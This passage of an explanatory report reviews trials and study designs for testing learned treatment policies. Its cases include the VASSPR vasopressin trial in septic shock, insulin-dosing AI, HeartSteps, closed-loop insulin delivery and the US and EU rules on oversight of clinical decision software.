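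The investigators built the thresholds into the hospitals' ordering software. A clinician could order norepinephrine and vasopressin together, and a nurse would start the vasopressin once the dose of the other drugs reached the threshold. If a clinician ordered a vasopressor for septic shock without vasopressin, an alert could offer to add it. Clinicians could still start vasopressin at a different threshold or not at all, and the main analysis counted every patient under the assigned strategy regardless. VASSPR measured the effect of recommending a threshold, which is smaller than the effect of following it if clinicians often ignore the recommendation.

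Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reported the results in October, after *JAMA* published them. Among 3,959 adults, early vasopressin did not improve survival over 28 days, shorten hospital stays or improve recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common in the early group, but this did not significantly affect the outcomes that matter to patients. Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that clinicians can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before starting an expensive drug that the patient may not need.

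How far this rules out a benefit depends on the trial's size and how many patients the thresholds could affect. A patient whose vasopressor dose never reaches 0.1 gets the same treatment under both strategies. The investigators expected about 70% of patients to reach that dose, and 40% of those to die under the higher threshold. The table shows how often a trial of 3,959 patients would find a statistically significant difference under their assumptions, with overall mortality of 33%.

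| Effect of early vasopressin in patients who reach 0.1 | Fall in mortality across all patients | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality falls from 40% to 32% | 5.4 points | About 95% |
| Mortality falls from 40% to 35% | 3.5 points | About 65% |
| Mortality falls from 40% to 38% | 1.4 points | About 15% |

The top row is the effect the investigators planned the trial to detect. The middle row shows what the effect would be if the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 measured the effect of starting early, which it does not. The bottom row uses the 5% relative reduction from the pooled vasopressin trials that *ABC'S of AI* cites. VASSPR is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but it could easily have missed a small one.

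### Why VASSPR enrolled more patients than planned

ClinicalTrialsFind's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* gives the registered enrolment as 2,050, little more than half the final number. The difference appears to be due to timing. Each hospital was to stop enrolling when it changed to a new electronic record system, and 2,050 was based on a cautious estimate of when that would happen. The reason for a large overshoot matters because investigators who extend a trial after seeing disappointing results raise the risk of a false positive.

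The estimate was based on 16 months of enrolment at the lead hospital and 12 at each of the others, or 160 hospital-months in all. In the final schedule, enrolment lasted 18 months at the lead hospital and 14 at each of the others, or 186 hospital-months. At the expected rate, the extra time would have added only about 330 patients. Most of the excess arose because each hospital enrolled about 21 patients a month on average instead of 13. The trial had no exclusion criteria and identified patients automatically from vasopressor orders. The monitoring board reviewed the data during the trial and did not ask for an extension.

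### VASSPR and the OVISS rule

VASSPR tested much of what distinguishes the learned OVISS rule from observed practice. Its investigators did not set out to test the rule, since the trial began in February 2024, before the OVISS study appeared. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas 31% received it, and VASSPR's lower threshold also gives the drug to many patients with milder shock. If giving vasopressin to more patients, and sooner, saved many lives on average, VASSPR should have shown it.

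The rule starts vasopressin early in only some patients. The middle half of the norepinephrine doses at which it starts vasopressin, from 0.08 to 0.45 µg/kg/min, spans almost the same range as VASSPR's two thresholds. Suppose early vasopressin lowers mortality by 4 percentage points in half of patients and raises it by 4 points in the other half. VASSPR would show no difference in mortality between its strategies, but a rule that correctly sorted the patients would reduce mortality by 2 points compared with either threshold.

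The individualized rule therefore remains a possible hypothesis, but its supporters now need evidence that it sorts patients correctly. The OVISS records can provide that evidence only under the assumption that there is no hidden confounding. VASSPR can provide some, because its investigators planned exploratory comparisons of the effect of early vasopressin by age, sex, source of infection, kidney disease, heart disease, severity of organ failure, and whether the shock began in the community or in hospital. These comparisons don't include lactate or time since the onset of shock, two of the main inputs to the OVISS rule.

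Some clinicians took the OVISS rule's median starting dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min as a sign that hospitals should lower their thresholds. VASSPR weakens this simpler reading of OVISS because it found no benefit from lowering a threshold, though it did not test 0.20 itself. The same result could in principle occur if an intermediate threshold were better than both higher and lower ones, but nobody has given a good physiological reason to expect that.

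Records can still give the opposite impression. A month after VASSPR, de Nadal (2026) published *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, a study of one hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin at 0.25 µg/kg/min. There, 30.6% of patients died when care followed the protocol and 52.6% when it did not. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of death were 2.27 times as high without adherence (95% CI, 1.08 to 4.85).

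This comparison has the same weakness as concordance analyses of learned policies. By subtraction, 63 of the 98 patients whose care followed the protocol never received vasopressin and did not reach the dose that called for it, which means many of them had milder shock. The 57 patients whose care departed from the protocol were 19 who started vasopressin too early and 38 who reached the threshold but never received it, so even a causal association would not show whether clinicians should start sooner or later. De Nadal warns that confounding and timing could explain the result and asks for prospective studies.

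### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Investigators had independently been testing a similar change in emergency departments, mainly out of concern that excess fluid damages organs.

CLOVERS, a US trial published in 2023, enrolled 1,563 patients whose blood pressure stayed low after an initial one to three litres of fluid. For the next 24 hours, one group received vasopressors early and little further fluid, while the other received more fluid, with vasopressors only as a rescue treatment. By day 90, 14.0% of the restricted-fluid group and 14.9% of the group given more fluid had died before going home, a difference of −0.9 percentage points (95% CI −4.4 to 2.6). Wesley Self, one of the investigators, took the result to mean that restoring blood pressure quickly may matter more than the method used (Medical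 Xpress, 2023).

The AI Clinician's original score implied that its policy would halve mortality, but the most favourable end of the CLOVERS interval is a fall of 4.4 percentage points. If the policy could halve deaths, a general shift from fluid to vasopressors would be unlikely to explain the gain, which would have to come from matching doses to individual patients.

*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, June 2026) reported a second trial, ARISE FLUIDS, led by investigators in Australia and New Zealand. It enrolled adults who arrived at an emergency department in septic shock. According to ReachMD's *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (2026), 499 patients were to receive restricted fluid with early vasopressors, and 501 were to receive larger volumes of fluid with later vasopressors. The main outcome was the number of days alive and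 out of hospital up to day 90. This reflects how quickly patients recover as well as whether they survive, whereas the AI Clinician's reward counted only survival.

One clinician commenting on the abstract noted that mortality was higher in the early-vasopressor group, though the difference was not statistically significant. With 500 patients in each group and mortality around 20%, the margin of error on such a difference would be about 5 percentage points, so the higher mortality is weak evidence of harm. It does not support the hypothesis that early vasopressors save lives.

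Neither CLOVERS nor ARISE FLUIDS tested the AI Clinician's policy, and the differences between trial and policy are larger than in the case of OVISS and VASSPR. Both trials concerned the first hours of emergency treatment, while the AI Clinician covers up to three days in intensive care. The AI Clinician also recommended no vasopressor 70% of the time, so its policy was not to give vasopressors to everyone. CLASSIC, an earlier trial, is closer in setting because it took place in intensive care. It found no difference in 90-day mortality between restricted and standard fluid, but it did not prescribe the policy's vasopressor doses.

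*To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, from St Emlyn's, describes EVIS, a British trial of early vasopressors in sepsis, as still running. If EVIS also finds no average benefit from this general strategy, researchers would have to justify a trial of a learned fluid policy by the policy's ability to match treatment to the patient.

### The Cleveland Clinic pilot

CASPER-Pilot, a study at the Cleveland Clinic, addresses whether alerts change treatment enough to compare two groups, a practical problem that any trial of a learned rule will face. DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* lists the study as recruiting, with 300 patients planned at one site and a last update in March 2026.

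The investigators randomly assign patients to early vasopressin or to the usual timing. For the early group, the hospital's record system prompts the clinician to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches a set dose. Veeva's *early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock* requires patients to be in the medical intensive care unit, on more than 5 µg of norepinephrine a minute (0.06 µg/kg/min at 80 kg) and on no other drug of this kind.

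The main aim is to find out whether the prompts produce two groups that start vasopressin at clearly different norepinephrine doses. Syfrah says the investigators will also record how often the starting dose falls within the assigned range and how closely clinicians follow the prompts. They will compare clinical outcomes too, but 150 patients in each group are far too few to settle a question about mortality. The pilot's rule is a fixed dose that no algorithm learned, but the result will still be useful to anyone planning a trial of OVISS, whose rule also depends on clinicians responding to a prompt.

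### Randomizing patients to a policy or to usual care

The most direct test of a learned policy is to randomly assign some patients to clinicians who see its recommendations and others to usual care. This measures the policy's overall effect, including the effects of clinicians accepting some recommendations and rejecting others. The main drawback is that the policy and the clinicians would have chosen the same treatment for some patients. These patients cannot benefit from the policy, but they are in both groups and so dilute the measured effect.

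To find a fall of d in mortality p with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

n = 2 × 7.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

patients in each group, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With mortality of 30% and a fall of 4 percentage points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.21 / 0.04², or about 2,060.

This assumes that the policy changes every patient's treatment. A more realistic figure comes from OVISS, where the rule and the clinicians must differ on who gets vasopressin in at least 56% of patients, the gap between 87% and 31%. If mortality falls by 4 points in those 56% and stays the same in the rest, the average fall is 2.24 points, and the trial needs about 6,560 patients in each group.

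| Share of patients whose treatment changes | Average fall in mortality | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 points | 2,060 |
| 80% | 3.2 points | 3,220 |
| 56% | 2.24 points | 6,560 |
| 25% | 1.0 point | 32,900 |
| 10% | 0.4 points | 206,000 |

Halving the share of patients whose treatment the policy changes quadruples the number of patients the trial needs. A cautious policy that differs from clinicians' choices for one patient in ten is therefore nearly impossible to test this way, even if its advice for those patients is excellent.

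Clinicians dilute the effect further when they decline the advice. If they follow the OVISS rule in 60% of disagreements, treatment changes in only about a third of patients, and each group needs about 18,200 patients. This assumes the recommendations they accept are no better or worse than the ones they reject.

Removing the unaffected patients afterwards is difficult. In the usual-care group, running the policy without showing clinicians its advice can reveal where it would have disagreed with them, but in the policy group, clinicians have already seen the advice, so nobody knows what they would have ordered without it. An analyst who drops patients from only one group, or uses different criteria for each, loses the balance that randomization created.

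Clinicians may also apply what they learn from one patient to the next. A doctor who sees the policy recommend vasopressin for several patients may also start it earlier in the usual-care group, which makes the groups more alike. Assigning whole hospitals by month, as VASSPR did, prevents both versions from running at the same time in one hospital, but clinicians still remember what they learned the month before.

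Assigning hospitals instead of individual patients reduces precision somewhat, because patients in the same hospital and month tend to have similar outcomes. The required number of patients rises by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per hospital-month and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With VASSPR's 21 patients per hospital-month and assumed correlation of 0.003, the factor is 1.06. Because this increase is small, the VASSPR design looks like a sensible model for trials of a learned policy.

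VASSPR's enrolment of patients without individual consent may not transfer to trials of other learned policies. The ethics board allowed it partly because both thresholds fell within usual care. A trial of a policy that recommends unusual doses could not rely on this argument, and seeking consent within minutes of the onset of shock is often impractical. Enrolment without consent makes recruitment easier, but it is easiest to justify for policies that stay near existing practice.

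### Randomizing only at disagreements

Investigators can avoid most of the dilution by randomizing patients only when the policy and the clinician disagree. The clinician enters the treatment she intends to give, and the software compares it with the policy's choice. If the two differ, random assignment determines whether she sees the policy's recommendation or proceeds with her own plan.

In the OVISS example, this trial would again need 2,060 patients in each group. To find those 4,120 disagreements, investigators would have to monitor about 7,350 patients, compared with 13,120 for the trial that randomizes everyone. The calculation assumes that mortality is also 30% among patients who trigger a disagreement. If these patients are less ill than average, fewer will die and the required numbers will change.

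The method estimates the policy's effect among patients for whom the policy and clinicians disagree. To predict the benefit for a whole hospital, an analyst multiplies that effect by the share of patients with disagreements, which here converts 4 points back to 2.24. Readers who see only the larger number could easily overestimate the benefit of adopting the policy.

When a rule makes a decision every hour, it may differ from the clinician's plan only by a short delay. Suppose the OVISS rule recommends starting vasopressin at 10:00 and the clinician intends to wait. If she would have started it at 11:00 anyway, randomizing this patient tests only a one-hour delay, which is unlikely to affect survival. The protocol therefore needs a minimum gap, for instance four hours, and a way to estimate the gap in advance from the clinician's stated plan. It also needs to specify whether a patient assigned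 to the policy follows it for the rest of her stay, which tests the policy from that point on, or only for this decision, which tests a single change followed by usual care.

Asking clinicians to commit to a plan also takes time and may change the plan. A doctor who has to record her reasoning every hour may become more careful, so the comparison group may get better care than patients ordinarily receive. The work of recording plans is tolerable for vasopressin, because one entry ("start now" or "start if norepinephrine reaches this dose") can cover several hours, but it would be considerable for a policy that chooses among 25 dose combinations every four hours.

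### Testing a rule on data from a finished trial

Trials that have already taken place can provide a cheaper first test. If investigators assigned two treatments at random, some patients received the treatment that a learned rule would have chosen for them, purely by chance. Their outcomes show how the rule performs. With equal chances of either treatment,

V̂ = (2 / N) × (deaths among patients whose assigned treatment matched the rule)

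This is importance sampling in which every patient whose assigned treatment matches the policy's recommendation gets a weight of 2. In a trial, analysts know the probability of each treatment, so hidden confounding cannot bias the comparison.

Suppose researchers simplify the OVISS rule so that, at each patient's first vasopressor dose, it assigns her to VASSPR's lower or higher threshold. An invented trial of 4,000 patients might have the following results.

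| | Assigned to early vasopressin | Assigned to late vasopressin |
|---|---|---|
| Rule recommends early | 1,000, of whom 280 die | 1,000, of whom 320 die |
| Rule recommends late | 1,000, of whom 320 die | 1,000, of whom 280 die |

Mortality is 30% under either strategy, so the original trial would show no difference. Under the rule, it is 2 × (280 + 280) / 4,000, or 28%. This 2-percentage-point advantage over treating everyone early comes entirely from the bottom row and has a margin of error of about 2 points. A trial the size of VASSPR could therefore detect a good sorting rule, but only just, and would probably miss a mediocre one.

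Researchers would have to fix the rule before seeing the outcomes. If they tried hundreds of versions and reported the best, they would repeat the selection problem that affected the AI Clinician's 500 candidate policies, and randomization wouldn't prevent it. They also can't use VASSPR to evaluate the full OVISS rule, because that rule may recommend starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20, and VASSPR assigned nobody to start at that dose. Some clinicians will have started there anyway, but they chose which patients to treat, so the comparison would again be observational.

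Even so, this is the obvious next step for OVISS. It puts no new patients at risk, and Peltan and colleagues planned to make de-identified data available on request after publishing the main results. If the simplified rule does no better than chance at separating patients who benefit from early vasopressin from those who do not, a new trial of 13,000 patients would be hard to justify. If it does well, the case for funding the trial would be much stronger than it is with the OVISS records alone.

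### Randomizing again as treatment proceeds

Randomizing patients only once provides little evidence about the best sequence of decisions. Sequential multiple assignment randomized trials address this by randomizing patients again at each stage of treatment. This design suits learned policies because their next recommendation depends on how the patient has responded so far.

A trial could enroll 4,000 patients whose norepinephrine dose has reached 0.1 µg/kg/min and randomly assign half to start vasopressin at once and half to wait. If 1,000 of the patients who wait get worse and reach 0.25, a second randomization could assign 500 of them to start then and 500 to wait until 0.4. The trial would then provide evidence on three strategies: starting vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches 0.1, 0.25 or 0.4 µg/kg/min.

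| Strategy | Patients whose care matched it | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Start at 0.25 if the dose gets there | 1,000 who never reached 0.25 and 500 who started then | 1,333 |
| Start at 0.4 if the dose gets there | 1,000 who never reached 0.25 and 500 who kept waiting | 1,333 |

Patients who were randomized twice get a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 2, so the effective sample size for the later thresholds is below 1,500. The 1,000 patients who never reached 0.25 count towards both of those strategies, so the investigators can make three comparisons with far fewer patients than three separate trials would need.

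The second randomization also removes hidden confounding from the decision to add vasopressin for a worsening patient. Investigators can therefore study which recorded measurements, such as lactate or how fast the norepinephrine dose is rising, predict who benefits from starting vasopressin at that point. They could then build a new rule from the randomized evidence and compare it with the OVISS rule.

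Randomizing each patient repeatedly works for two or three decisions. With ten randomizations between two options, only about 4 of 4,000 patients would match any given treatment sequence throughout, and hospital records have the same shortage of matching patients. Investigators could use repeated randomization to study the few moments when they think a change in treatment matters most. To learn whether the whole policy helps, they would still have to assign patients to follow it from start to finish.

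## Systems that guide or set treatment in real patients

Learned systems already affect real people in diabetes care and in programs that encourage exercise. Their control over treatment ranges from none, when a system runs alongside ordinary care without showing its output, to direct control of an insulin pump. Sepsis policies have had little or no control, so most of the evidence on giving systems more control comes from other conditions.

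### Silent running

During silent running, clinicians do not see the system's output, and according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, the output should also stay out of the medical record. Silent running can reveal faults that retrospective tests miss. *The silent trial* describes an AI model that detects blocked urine flow in infants with swollen kidneys. Its AUC, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live patients.

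Running a sepsis policy silently would show how often measurements are missing when a decision is due and whether laboratory results arrive in time. The AI Clinician was sometimes given results before clinicians could have seen them, which is impossible in a live system. Silent running would also show how often the policy disagrees with clinicians, which investigators need to know to plan a trial's size.

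Clinicians can also check for unsafe recommendations. If they find none in 1,000, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, using the standard approximation of 3/n for the upper 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a hospital with 20 septic patients, each needing a decision every four hours, would get an unsafe recommendation about every three days.

Silent running can't measure benefit, because every patient still receives ordinary care. The kidney team could score its model because doctors can find out whether an infant has a blockage, but they have no way to learn whether a patient who died would have survived on a different dose. Researchers could compare patients whose care matched the hidden recommendations with the rest, but that would only repeat a concordance analysis on newer data.

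*AI as an intervention* suggests using silent trials to measure an early outcome linked to the one that matters. In sepsis, this might be blood pressure an hour after each dose. Researchers could then check whether the policy's model predicts the effects of the doses clinicians chose, but they would learn nothing about the effects of any different doses the policy would have chosen.

The patients in a silent trial have also reached their condition under ordinary care. Once a policy changes treatment, patients will reach conditions that used to be rare, and Zhao warns that the policy may be unreliable in those conditions even if it transfers well at first. According to the 2026 review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, silent trials vary widely and have no formal guidance. A developer's statement that a system passed a silent trial therefore means little without a list of what the trial tested.

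### Insulin doses that doctors approve

Insulin dosing suits a learned policy better than sepsis treatment does, because staff measure blood glucose several times a day and can soon see whether a dose was right. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, developed the policy RL-DITR from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. One part of the system learned to predict how a patient's glucose would change. A second part learned to choose doses by testing them against those predictions, and was also trained to stay close to the doses doctors had given.

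The glucose predictions were rough, with an average error of 2.1 to 2.3 mmol/L against a target range only about 6 mmol/L wide (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). The doses looked better. The team compared the policy and 15 doctors with an expert panel for 40 patients.

| Who chose the insulin dose | Average difference from the panel's dose (units) |
|---|---|
| Doctors with 1–3 years of experience | 1.46 |
| Doctors with 4–7 years of experience | 1.27 |
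| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
| Doctors with 8–20 years of experience | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues then used the system to treat 16 patients for five days. Doctors could reject its doses but adopted 90.2% of them. Between the first and last 24 hours, mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. No patient had severe low blood glucose. But there was no comparison group, and the patients were in hospital specifically to get their glucose under control, so many would probably have improved anyway. The trial shows that the system can work on a ward, but it doesn't establish whether the system works better than a doctor.

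Some of the same researchers ran a randomized trial of an AI system for dosing insulin, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). They describe the system as using machine learning but do not call it reinforcement learning. They assigned 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes, in three Chinese hospitals, to five days of insulin doses set by either the system or senior specialists. A doctor reviewed the system's doses during each morning's round.

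Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the specialists' group, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% CI, −2.7 to 8.0). The investigators had decided beforehand to accept the system if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 6 points, or about 86 minutes a day. The system met this criterion because the largest disadvantage within the interval was 2.7 points, or about 39 minutes a day. The interval also includes zero, so the trial does not show that the system was better. No patient in either group had severe low blood glucose.

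Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so patients received nearly the same treatment as they would have under full automation. This is some evidence that automation could work in this setting. However, doctors may have prevented harm by rejecting the other eight doses. If all eight were dangerous, an automated system would have given one dangerous dose in every 95. The investigators also excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and doctors had already chosen the type of insulin treatment before the system set any doses.

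These systems mainly reproduce expert dosing. They could be useful where specialists are scarce, and Ying and colleagues note that fewer than a third of people treated with insulin for type 2 diabetes reach their treatment goals. Finding treatments that experts have missed is a more ambitious goal, and agreement with an expert panel is not evidence that a system can do it.

The comparison group also affects how good a system looks. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Algorithm That Recommends Insulin Dose Adjustments Shows Promise* (2026) covers a University of Virginia trial in which an algorithm recommended weekly insulin doses for type 2 diabetes. Time in the safe range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the algorithm and from 50.2% to 55.3% with self-monitoring. The gain was 16 points larger with the algorithm. That difference is far bigger than in the Shanghai trial, which compared its system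 with a senior specialist instead of patients managing alone.

A cancer dosing system from the National University of Singapore learned from each patient's response to treatment. According to NUS Medicine's *Right patient, right dose, right time*, clinicians accepted 97.2% of the doses it recommended for 10 patients with advanced tumours, and some patients received doses about 20% lower on average. Because the study was small and had no randomized comparison, it can't show whether the lower doses controlled the cancer as well as higher doses would have.

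Randomized evidence on such systems is still limited. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven trials, five of them in type 1 diabetes, from a search up to July 2026. None of the trials found an increase in severe low blood glucose. But they were small and short, and the systems differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results.

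### HeartSteps and learning by trying

A system that suggests walks can learn by trying suggestions and seeing what people do, which a sepsis policy can't. HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages inactive adults to be more active. Its developers began with a micro-randomized trial, which randomizes each participant many times instead of once. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that such trials measure how a suggestion affects a near-term outcome, and how that effect varies over time and with circumstances such as the weather.

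The first trial lasted 42 days and involved 37 adults, according to *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019). A later one, ADAPT, enrols patients recovering from heart disease. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes its design, in which the app randomly decides twice a day whether to send an activity suggestion, with a probability of 0.5. Over three months, each participant contributes about 180 randomized decisions, and 50 participants would contribute 9,000. Because the app sends suggestions at random, participants' mood or health that day can't bias the comparison.

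The second version of HeartSteps used the data from the first trial to design an algorithm that keeps learning while people use the app. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* identifies the method as Thompson sampling. Every night, the algorithm updates its estimate of how each participant responds to walking suggestions. In the simplest form of the method, it then sends a suggestion with a probability equal to the chance that the suggestion helps:

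P(send) = P(effect > 0, given the data so far)

Suppose the estimated effect is 40 extra steps in the next half-hour, with a standard error of 40. The chance that the true effect is positive is about 84%, so the app sends a suggestion with that probability. If the participant gets tired of the messages and the estimate falls to zero, the probability drops to 50%. The algorithm therefore uses what it has learned while continuing to test it. It also records each probability, so researchers know π₀ exactly, whereas with hospital records they have to estimate it.

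Such rapid experiments are acceptable only because a badly timed suggestion does little harm. Their number is still limited, because too many messages burden people, who then stop responding.

An outcome that provides quick feedback can also be the wrong one to target. The second version of HeartSteps aimed to increase steps in the 30 minutes after a suggestion. Gazi and colleagues report that people's feelings about exercise better predict whether they will keep exercising, so the third version will aim to improve those feelings instead.

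Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial in this area, PEARL, and reported it in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*. They randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups and included 7,711 in the main analysis. One group received no messages. The other three received one message a day, chosen at random, by a fixed rule based on a questionnaire, or by a learning algorithm, depending on the group.

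| Compared with | Extra daily steps with the learning algorithm, first month | Second month (main outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | Not statistically significant |
| Fixed rule | 238 | Not statistically significant |

The messages improved the trial's main outcome, but the trial did not establish that learning which message to send was better than choosing at random. This may be partly because of how often the algorithm itself chose messages at random. The paper's formula implies that it did so for 70–80% of the messages in the learning group, but the next sentence implies 20–30%. If the higher figure is right, the learning and random groups received very similar messages.

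### The case for automation from closed-loop insulin

The best case for automated treatment is closed-loop insulin delivery, in which a sensor measures glucose every few minutes and software adjusts an insulin pump without waiting for approval.

1. The effect of a dose appears within hours, so the software can correct its own mistakes.
2. Glucose has an accepted target range, and the sensor measures it directly.
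3. Each adjustment is small, and the software can stop insulin when glucose is low.
4. If the sensor fails, the pump can return to a preset rate and the patient can take over.
5. No clinician could adjust the dose every few minutes, day and night.

Ying and colleagues cite three randomized trials in which closed-loop insulin delivery improved glucose control in type 2 diabetes. One of them, published by Bally, Thabit and colleagues in 2018, enrolled 136 hospital patients. Glucose was in the target range 66% of the time with closed-loop delivery and 42% with conventional injections, and patients on closed-loop delivery did not spend more time at low levels.

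Automated insulin delivery systems usually calculate doses from an explicit model of how insulin lowers glucose, rather than with a learned treatment policy. Rodrigues and colleagues describe an exception, AIDANET, which uses a small neural network. Six adults with type 1 diabetes used it for one week and their usual system for another. When they did not enter their meals into AIDANET, their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time. With a simplified mealtime dose, it was in range 70.5% of the time.

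AIDANET's network had learned to copy a conventional controller. In 99% of cases its small doses differed from the controller's by less than 0.032 units, and they never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. The trial is therefore evidence that a neural network can safely carry out a known dosing method, at least for a week in six people, but it did not test a policy that departs from known methods.

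### Why this success does not carry over to sepsis

Most of what makes closed-loop insulin safe is missing from a policy like the AI Clinician.

| | Closed-loop insulin | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the system aims for | Glucose in range | Survival at 90 days |
| When a mistake becomes visible | Within hours | After weeks, and only across many patients |
| Basis of the rule | Usually a model of known physiology | Past treatment and outcomes |
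| Evidence in patients | Randomized trials | None |

The delay makes harm hard to detect. Suppose an automated policy raised mortality in septic shock from 30% to 34%. Confirming the increase would take about 2,060 patients treated under the policy and as many without it. A hospital with 21 such patients a month, the average in VASSPR, would need more than eight years to treat 2,060, and about 80 of them would die because of the policy. By contrast, if a closed-loop system gave too much insulin, the problem would be apparent on the first day.

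Blood pressure also responds quickly to norepinephrine, so software could hold it near 65 mm Hg much as it holds glucose in range. A clinician would set the target, and the software would adjust the dose to reach it. The AI Clinician instead selects how much fluid and vasopressor to give, and a steady blood pressure does not show that those amounts improve survival.

Dose limits are easier to transfer. Zhao recommends building absolute limits into a system instead of relying on large penalties, because an algorithm may still select a penalized action when the predicted reward outweighs the penalty. An absolute limit would have prevented the hazardous choices that remained after Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with penalties, though it would not make the policy's other choices correct.

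### The cost of waiting for a trial

Waiting for proof can lead to more deaths or fewer, depending on how likely the policy is to work. Suppose a group of hospitals treats 10,000 patients with septic shock a year and would use a policy for ten years. The policy would either prevent 200 deaths a year or cause 200. The hospitals can adopt it for everyone now, or use it for a random half of patients for two years and then keep it only if it works. The table assumes that the trial correctly shows whether the policy works and that, without a trial, nobody would notice if it were harmful.

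| Probability that the policy is better | Expected lives saved by adopting now | Expected lives saved by running the trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 800 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| 90% | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 95% | 1,800 | 1,700 |

The trial is the better choice unless the hospitals are more than 90% sure that the policy works, partly because half the patients receive the policy during the trial. Patients therefore lose less from testing than advocates of faster use tend to suggest. Past records seem unlikely to justify that much confidence in a sepsis policy, since random treatment has scored highest in the same kind of evaluation.

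If monitoring revealed within a month that the policy was causing deaths, the hospitals would lose only about 17 patients before stopping it. Even at a probability of 50%, adopting it at once would then save about 990 lives on average, more than the trial would. Fast and reliable feedback can justify using a system earlier, but a policy aimed at survival in sepsis doesn't have such feedback.

*Precision medicine in sepsis*, a November 2026 review, similarly proposes that AI should bring information together for clinicians and show where it disagrees with their assessment. The review adds that any treatment the AI recommends should first go through a randomized comparison.

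### When US law treats decision support as a device

In the United States, software that recommends treatment is a medical device, and therefore subject to federal oversight, unless it meets four conditions set by Congress. The current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29. The guidance is not binding. To escape regulation as a device, software must do all of the following:

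1. It must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It must work with medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a published guideline.
3. It must support or make recommendations to a health professional.
4. It must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Under the first condition, the FDA treats one blood glucose result as medical information, but repeated readings from a glucose sensor as a pattern. Software that calculates insulin doses from those readings is therefore a device, even if a doctor approves every dose. The same would presumably apply to a sepsis policy that analysed a continuous blood pressure signal.

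Under the third condition, software may inform a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. The 2026 guidance relaxes this slightly. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software just because it gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It would be hard to claim that only one option is appropriate when a learned policy disagrees with most clinicians, since their choice is usually considered appropriate too.

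Independent review is the condition that matters most for bedside use. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the FDA recommends disclosing which patients the software is meant for, what data it needs, and, in plain terms, how its developers built and validated it. Another law firm, Covington, points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that a professional may be unable to review software independently if the decision is time-critical. The FDA has not defined "time-critical". According to the National Law Review, the agency will also consider how automated the software is.

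A policy that recommends vasopressor doses in septic shock would probably count as a device on these grounds. The decision is urgent, and clinicians cannot reconstruct a policy with 750 states in the few minutes they have. Device status brings a policy under the FDA's oversight but does not prevent a hospital from using it.

The condition covers whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, not whether they review it well. In the experiments described earlier, explanations did not help doctors reject bad advice, so software could disclose everything the FDA recommends and still lead clinicians into automation bias.

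### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

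An override button alone would not meet this standard if clinicians rarely recognise when to use it. Before the duties take effect, developers could test whether clinicians recognise when to override the system, using a simulated ward like the one Festor and colleagues used.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has approved a pilot in which an AI system can renew prescriptions without a doctor's decision on each one. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first such program that a US state has approved. The company Doctronic runs the system under a 12-month agreement that relaxes some of the usual rules.

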